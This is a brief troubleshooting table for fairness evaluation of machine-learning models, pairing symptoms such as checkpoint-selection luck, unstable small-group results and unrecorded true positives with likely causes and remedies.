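| The gap is small on validation data and larger on test data | Someone chose the luckiest of many checkpoints | Treat checkpoints within one standard error as tied |
| A group's result changes greatly between seeds or depends on a few people | The group is too small | Report counts and intervals, and collect more data |
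| Results got worse after adding a second set of weights | A few examples dominate training | Calculate the effective number of examples |
| Group thresholds on the unweighted model do equally well | Reweighting only moved whole groups up or down | Use thresholds if the group is known and the law allows it |
| Recorded false positives rose in a group with poor access to diagnosis or credit | The records may miss true positives | Check a random sample independently before calling them errors |
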